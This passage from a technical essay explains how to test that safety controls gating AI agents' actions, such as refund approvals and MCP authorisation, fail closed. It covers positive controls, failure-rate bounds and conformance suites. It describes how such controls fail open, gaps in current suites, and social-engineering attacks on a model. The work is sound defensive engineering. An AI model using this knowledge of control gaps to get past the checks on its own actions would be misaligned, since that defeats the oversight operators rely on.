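A negative test should fail when the safety control is broken, so it needs a positive control, as Shaw's check for missing decisions did. The tester could replace the refund control with one that allows everything and rerun the suite. If a test still passes, something else is stopping the refund, or the oracle can't detect the payment.

Running a test against a control that allows everything doesn't show which check the test exercises. To find that out, the tester can remove one check at a time. If a test with an expired approval still passes after the expiry check is removed, the test never depended on the expiry date.

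Jinliang Xu describes such an experiment on copies of OpenAgenet's services. The experiment removed three checks one at a time: which resources a service may show, registration credentials, and whether information is out of date. The complete system accepted none of the bad cases, and each weakened version accepted the case designed to test its missing check. Shaw's self-test with ten planted faults had the same purpose. Such experiments belong in an isolated copy with test money, because a successful one pays a refund that should have been blocked.

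The suite also needs valid requests that must succeed, because a control that denies everything passes every negative test. So does a working control that has lost its connection to the payment system.

| System under test | Forbidden refund | Valid refund | Negative test alone | Both tests together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound control | not paid | paid | pass | pass |
| Control that denies everything | not paid | not paid | pass | fail |
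| Payment system disconnected | not paid | not paid | pass | fail |
| Control that allows everything | paid | paid | fail | fail |

The valid request should differ from the forbidden one only in the point under test. The valid request should also fail during an outage, so the tester has to send it before the outage and again after the repair.

Some tests require a control to admit some actions and refuse others. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a gate that admits an agent's action if it has a signed pass. In one test, eight processes competed for a quota of three, and the gate admitted three and refused five. A gate that always refused or always admitted would fail this test.

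### What zero failures can establish

Suppose every test is sound and the control never fails. How often might it still fail in future? Let *p* be the chance that it fails in a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
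|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a control passes every one of more than about 30 runs, three divided by the number of runs is close to the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. The bound is a limit, not an estimate, so a control that passes all of five runs may well never fail. But a control that failed in 45% of database crashes would still have about one chance in 20 of passing all five.

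The 4.2% bound for Shaw's 70 runs applies to the average failure rate over the whole mix, which included five runs with no fault. Each fault had five runs, so the bound for any single fault is 45%. *ZeroGate* has ten test scenarios with one run each, so the bound for each scenario would be 95%. *ZeroGate* rightly says that these scenarios don't estimate how often failures occur.

A planted instruction counts as a run only if it reaches the control. In the earlier test, only three of the 100 did, so the bound is 63% rather than the roughly 3% it would be if all 100 had.

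### Why thousands of requests may count as five runs

Shaw's 70 runs produced 125,112 decisions. Putting that number into the formula gives a bound of 0.0024%, which Shaw rejects because requests in the same run share a crash and so aren't independent. Most requests also arrive when nothing can go wrong. When Shaw deliberately weakened the database, every lost decision had reached its client between 2 milliseconds before the kill command and 75 milliseconds after it. At 30 requests per second, only two or three of the roughly 2,200 requests in a run fall in that interval. The others would probably have survived whether or not the database was weakened, so the number of crashes is a much better measure of the evidence than the number of requests.

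Reusing test cases causes a similar problem. If Song Xu's trials with lost replies were independent, the probability of the difference in repeated actions between the simplest system and the full one arising by chance would be about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. But the trials reused 12 cases. Counting by case, the full system did better in eight and tied in four, which gives a probability of about 0.008, or 0.10 after correcting for 13 comparisons. Song Xu offers this second calculation only as an illustration. The benefit is probably real, since the full system has a mechanism designed to prevent repeats, but the evidence for it comes from only 12 cases.

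Repeating a test adds nothing if the outcome can't vary. A control that correctly handles a request with a missing amount will normally do so every time, so sending that request 1,000 times shows no more than sending it once. Repetition is useful when chance affects the outcome, as it does with crashes and simultaneous requests, but the tester should still start each run from a fresh state and vary when the fault occurs.

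A bound on the failure rate covers only the kinds of faults that were tested. Seventy successful runs with crashed and frozen services can't show how often the control would fail when given a forged approval or a corrupted policy file. The tests in *ZeroGate* likewise leave out power cuts, corrupted storage and a dishonest host. Even within one kind of test, the bound holds only for requests like those in the sample, and an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. If one amount in a million makes the control pay by mistake, 1,000 random amounts have about a 0.1% chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the amount can use it every time.

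## What conformance suites should certify

A company that buys a refund control may not have the source code or a spare payment system to run all these tests itself, so it has to rely on somebody else's results. A conformance suite, which is a fixed set of tests for whether an implementation meets a specification, makes those results comparable because every product is tested the same way.

### From a requirement to a verdict

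One test from the suite of the Agent Identity Protocol, a specification for controls that check agents' tool calls, has these parts:

1. The requirement is that the control blocks any tool missing from the policy's list of permitted tools.
2. The fixed input is a policy that permits only a file-reading tool, and a call to a file-deleting tool.
3. The expected result is the answer BLOCK, a particular error code and a flag that marks a violation.
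4. The verdict is a pass if the control's output matches all three.

The project then publishes a list of implementations and the level each has reached. The people who write the suite decide in advance which answers are correct, so a tester doesn't need to judge each response. Anyone can run the same test a year later and see whether the answer has changed.

### Wycheproof's list of known mistakes

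C2SP's *Wycheproof* is a volunteer-maintained collection of test inputs and expected results for cryptographic software, and it issues no certificates. A developer writes a small program that feeds the inputs to a library and compares its answers with the expected results.

Many of the inputs reproduce earlier mistakes. Google's encryption library, BoringSSL, includes a copy of one Wycheproof file with 474 tests of ECDSA signatures. Some of the tests use signatures containing zeros, and the file's notes link them to CVE-2022-21449, the flaw that made Java accept a signature of two zeros for any message. Feisty Duck's *Two Zeros Bypass Java's ECDSA Signature Check* reports that Neil Madden, who discovered the flaw, said Wycheproof would have caught it. The mistake entered Java in version 15, when new Java code replaced an older C++ implementation. Developers should rerun the tests after a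 rewrite like that.

Wycheproof's maintainers used to run tests against particular libraries themselves. They stopped because this found flaws only after developers had added the faulty code, and perhaps released it. They now urge developers to run the tests on every change.

Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) describes how an intern at the security company followed this advice with a third-party JavaScript library that has more than 10 million downloads a week. The failed tests revealed five vulnerabilities, two of them serious. In one, the library accepted altered versions of a genuine signature on the same message. If a refund control recognised used approvals by their signatures, an altered signature could make a used approval look new, much as an added space did in Vault.

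The other serious flaw made the library reject about one valid signature in four billion. Random testing would almost never find such a case, but a fixed list of test cases can include it. The flaw was still unfixed in November 2025, more than a year after Trail of Bits had told the maintainers.

A failed test isn't always a vulnerability. Trail of Bits had to read the code behind each failure to separate real flaws from false alarms, and the notes in BoringSSL's copy describe some deviations as usually harmless.

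### What an OpenID certificate claims

OpenID Connect is a standard that lets a website accept a login from another service, such as an employer's. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes the standard, launched a certification programme in April 2015. According to the foundation's *What is Self-Certification*, a certificate is a company's own declaration that its deployment conforms, made after it has run the foundation's tests. Each certificate covers one deployment, gives the date and never expires.

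The OpenID Foundation's *Trademark Usage Policy* (2026) limits how a company may advertise the result. The company may not use the "OpenID Certified" mark to imply that the foundation endorses its product. It may use the mark only with the deployment it tested, and must remove the mark from its website once the certification is no longer active or accurate. The foundation can sue over misuse or refer it to the US Federal Trade Commission.

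The programme includes negative tests. The OpenID Foundation's *Conformance Testing for RPs* describes one from a since-retired suite, which acted as the login service and sent the website a token with an invalid signature. The website passed only if it rejected the token. The suite usually couldn't detect what the website had done, so the tester decided whether it had passed and submitted a screenshot of the error message, which is weak evidence of a refusal, as in the free5GC case.

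To certify software for Brazil's open banking system, companies must run the tests on the OpenID Foundation's server and submit logs or screenshots showing how their software behaved. But the suite uses test keys and certificates, so the foundation's *FAPI RP Conformance Testing & Certification Submission Overview for Open Banking Brazil* warns that a tester may have to disable some of the software's checks. The version that passes may therefore be less strict than the one customers use, or it may go into service with those checks still disabled. The suite also doesn't support idempotency, so it is poorly suited to testing whether a client pays twice when a reply is lost.

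A suite normally tests only what its specification requires. *Request for suggestions for tests for FAPI2-Baseline RP/client testing* describes a plan that left out tests with incorrect nonces for a newer financial standard, because that standard doesn't require clients to use nonces. A suite can also be stricter than its specification for incidental reasons. The OpenID suite never allowed unsigned login tokens, although the standard permits them in some circumstances. According to *query over updating certification tests to allow unsigned id_tokens*, this was partly because nobody had written the extra code to support them.

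### Five levels for agent controls

The Agent Identity Protocol has five conformance levels. A product must also pass the tests for every level below the one it claims.

| Level | What the tests cover | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | permitted and blocked tools, default deny, error codes | a tool that isn't on the list |
| Full | arguments, rate limits, look-alike characters, redaction of secrets | a file path outside the permitted folder |
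| Extended | approval by a person, time limits | a call that the person turns down |
| Identity | token signatures, expiry, revocation, replay | a token presented again |
| Server | web endpoints, encryption, authentication, distributed enforcement | a request without the required token |

This is a sensible order for building a control, but progress up the levels was limited. In April 2026, the project listed one implementation, its own reference proxy, at the Extended level. The Identity and Server levels were still in development, so no listed product had passed the tests for forged, expired or replayed tokens.

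The suite also doesn't test for broken dependencies, so a product could reach the top level and still fail open during an outage. None of the 11 test files the project lists covers a crashed policy store or a full log. The Server level's description mentions distributed enforcement, but its two files cover web endpoints and authentication.

Most of the tests check what the control returns, not what happens afterwards. In the file-deletion test, a control that returned BLOCK and then deleted the file would pass. The Basic tests also cover a monitor mode, in which a control must log forbidden calls but let them run, so a buyer who knows only that a product reached the Basic level can't tell whether it will block anything as installed.

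Anyone who contributes a test must first check that the reference proxy passes it. This helps catch mistakes in the test, but it doesn't show that the test can detect a faulty control.

### The official tests for MCP

The official suite for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does require that evidence. Under its contributor guide, *AGENTS.md*, each new group of tests must come with a deliberately broken implementation on which the check must report a problem, a positive control of the kind Shaw used.

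The suite tests development kits, the libraries programmers use to build Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients and servers. The protocol's *SDK Tiers* sorts the official kits into three tiers. The top tier requires a kit to pass 100% of the applicable tests, the second requires 80%, and the third has no minimum. Maintainers assess their own kits, and a working group approves the result. The group may demote a kit whose latest stable release keeps failing tests for four weeks.

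Whether the suite includes refusals depends mainly on the protocol's wording. Under the rule in the Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs*, a change to the protocol becomes final only when each "must", "must not", "should" and "should not" in it has a test or a documented reason for having none. A requirement to reject bad requests should therefore lead to a negative test. The rule has three large gaps for anyone interested in failing closed:

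- It covers only behaviour that the other party can observe, such as messages, status codes and dropped connections.
- It exempts advice on making an implementation more secure internally.
- It doesn't apply to changes that became final before the rule took effect.

At a 2026 MCP conference, the vendor Arcade criticised the suite's coverage. According to its *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, the authorisation tests checked only clients, and no test covered the header that identifies the website a request came from. If so, a server could pass every server test without having to reject a caller who lacked a valid token. Authorisation was in any case optional in the Model Context Protocol's May 2026 draft.

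The Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* records that in an August 2026 audit, the official PHP kit passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. It failed 38 of the 39 authorisation scenarios that counted. The maintainers had openly listed these failures in advance, but a buyer who saw only the server score would still have been misled.

A kit that fails ten of its 50 client tests still scores 80%, even if all ten test authorisation. A percentage is a reasonable measure of how many features a kit supports, but a bad measure of how well it refuses, because an attacker needs only one forgery that works.

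A conformance score should also state which versions of the protocol and the test suite it refers to. The developers of the web framework Plain noted that tests for the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) existed only in early "alpha" releases of the suite. Without version information, a 100% pass rate, such as the one MCP's blog announced for the official Ruby kit, is hard to interpret.

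### An interoperability event in December 2026

The OpenID Foundation has also organised tests of whether MCP products from different companies work together. It plans to present the results at a Gartner conference on 7–9 December 2026. Under its plan, *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event*, participants test each other's products and tick a box for each feature that works, and one ticked box is enough to succeed.

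Most steps in the test plan cover actions that should succeed, such as obtaining a token and using it. The main refusal it requires is an "unauthorised" status from a server that receives a request without a token. In one part, the service that issues tokens must also check a signature and the client's identity. But the plan describes no step in which a tester presents an expired, altered or reused token to see whether the other side refuses it.

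A feature gets a tick in a product's final results if it worked with at least one partner. In the plan's example, a login method fails with one client but works with others, and the final table shows only the tick. The foundation will also publish the individual reports, so readers can look for the failure there. This rule is fair for an event that tests whether products can work together, but it would be a poor rule for testing refusals, where one partner getting in without permission matters more than all the partners that were correctly refused.

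### Drafts and government work

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes best practices for identifying agents and deciding what they may do. It is an Internet-Draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. The draft is a work in progress, not a standard, and this version expires on 7 January 2027.

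Some of its requirements would make good tests, and others wouldn't:

- Every credential must have an expiry time, after which nobody may accept it. A tester can present an expired one.
- The language model must not have access to the agent's credentials. A tester can search everything that the agent sends to the model.
- Some implementations must "consider" the risk that somebody replays a message. No fixed input can reveal whether a developer has considered something.

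Kasselman and colleagues mention the usual remedies for replay, including short lifetimes and single-use identifiers, but only as typical practice. To support a conformance test, the text would have to require the software to refuse a reused message.

A suite could also cover audit records. A specification could require every control to record each decision in an audit log before releasing it, as Oathpost does. The test would fill the log's disk, request a valid refund and check that no money moves. The Agent Identity Protocol's list contains no such test.

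Saleme's *Every agent passport layer is grading its own exam* describes two US government efforts and says that neither is a programme for certifying controls. The standards agency NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with identity as one of its three main subjects. A June advisory on MCP from the National Security Agency recommends denying by default. Brazil's open banking system and a similar scheme in the United Arab Emirates do use OpenID certification, but for financial software in general rather than for agents.

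### Agreement or resistance

The Model Context Protocol's developers argue for shared tests on practical grounds. The maintainers of each software development kit (SDK) translate the same English specification into code and can make mistakes, so two SDKs that both claim to comply sometimes behave differently. A shared test gives every maintainer the same target, and if maintainers can't agree on the expected answer, they have found an ambiguity in the specification. Rerunning the test after each change also reveals regressions.

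Saleme, who builds a set of 474 attack tests for MCP and other agent software, objects that "Conformance proves agreement. It never proves resistance." One of Saleme's examples is the Agent Passport System, which gives agents signed identities and permissions. Its conformance suite checks that two implementations convert a record into the same bytes. Both could pass and still honour a revoked permission.

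That criticism is fair for suites that compare only formats, but "never" goes too far. Wycheproof tests known ways to forge signatures, so a library that passes resists those forgeries. OpenID's test with an invalid signature also checks for a refusal. The meaning of a pass depends on the suite's inputs and its pass criteria.

A fixed list of tests still can't show that a product resists attacks that aren't on the list. Oathpost's handwritten cases missed the very large numbers that its hook mishandled. An attacker can also read a public suite to see what it omits. Vendors could tune a product to the published inputs, for instance by rejecting the exact forged token in the test but not similar ones. Neither Saleme nor the programmes report a case of this, though the incentive is obvious. The OpenID Foundation sometimes adds tests after seeing defects in submitted products, which helps. MCP's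 tier assessments use a fixed release of the suite, so a new test doesn't count until a later assessment adopts it. This is fairer to maintainers, but it takes longer to expose a new kind of mistake.

Saleme's other complaint is that vendors test themselves. Uchibeke, for example, invited people to attack a model with and without a control. According to Saleme, social engineering succeeded 74.6% of the time against the model alone and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive policy. If those attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.3%, but only for attackers like these participants. Uchibeke acknowledges that the participants were self-selected and favored persuasion over attacks on the protocol.

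Saleme wants a neutral party to attack these controls, much as outside laboratories test payment terminals. Saleme's own product could fill a similar role, which is a reason for some caution, but Saleme acknowledges that the product doesn't yet test such controls. The OpenID Foundation describes self-certification as easier, quicker and much cheaper than third-party certification, but concedes that its trustworthiness depends on the company that certifies itself. A false declaration can damage that company's reputation and expose it to legal claims. ID Tech Wire's *OpenID Foundation Sets Date for Verifiable Credentials Conformance Self-Certification* (2025) reports that the foundation planned to add accreditation services in 2026.

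Self-run tests are adequate for finding bugs, because a developer who cheats gains nothing. They are weaker evidence for a buyer, particularly when the developer also decides whether the product passed.

### What a certificate could state

None of these programmes certifies that an agent's control fails closed, but several require or publish parts of what such a certification would need.

| What to state | Closest existing practice | What is missing |
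|---|---|---|
| Version | *Conformance evidence*, a software package's test record, identifies the exact copy of the MCP suite | no general rule for agent controls |
| Configuration | a UAE finance scheme prescribes the suite's settings | no rule that the product keep its shipped defaults |
| Bad inputs tried | Agent Identity Protocol and OpenID list their tests | replay tests for agents still in development |
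| Broken dependencies tried | Shaw's experiments | no shared suite |
| Side effects | OpenAgenet lists effects that must not occur | most Agent Identity Protocol tests check only the answer |
| Who ran the tests | OpenID calls its certificates self-certified | no independent tester for agent controls |
| When it lapses | MCP can demote a kit; the UAE scheme requires renewal | OpenID certificates never expire |

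Version records are the easiest part. *Conformance evidence*, which accompanies a package on the software registry Hex, gives the test date, the commands and a fingerprint of the suite. It also states that the developers exempted no known failures. A later version adds a fingerprint of the package's source code, so anyone can check whether the code has changed since the test.

A certificate for Oathpost's fail-closed setting, which isn't the default, would be accurate but could mislead a buyer who installed the product without changing its settings. The tester should run the suite on the product as shipped, then repeat it for any other setting the certificate mentions. Neither MCP's tier rules nor OpenID's certification rules require this.

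The MCP rule on test coverage would be worth copying for refusals. It uses a file with a row for every requirement, listing either a test or the reason it has no test, so the gaps are visible. A similar file for a refund control would list every input that could be missing or forged and every service that could break.

A certificate for the refund control could then read like this:

- **Product:** version 3.2, with the fingerprint of its code and its settings as shipped, in a mode that blocks forbidden calls.
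- **Inputs:** the control paid nothing in the 63 cases where one or more of its six inputs were missing. It refused forged, altered, expired and reused approvals.
- **Faults:** it paid no forbidden refund in 60 independent runs in which the database crashed, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in such crashes at 4.9%. Nobody tested a frozen policy engine.
- **Observation:** the tester read the payment ledger after each test and again an hour later. Valid refunds went through before and after each fault.
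- **Tester:** the vendor ran the tests, and nobody else has repeated them.
- **Lapse:** the certificate ends with the next release or any change to the settings.

The last condition is stricter than existing practice. Nebras's guidance for the UAE scheme requires renewal only for each major new version of the scheme's standards. That interval is reasonable only if the product stays the same, because a rewrite can introduce a flaw, as it did in Java. A vendor can automatically rerun the tests with bad inputs for every release. Crashing the database sixty times takes longer, so a vendor might repeat that test only when the code that handles errors or connects to the database has changed, and otherwise give the date of the earlier test for that part of the certificate.
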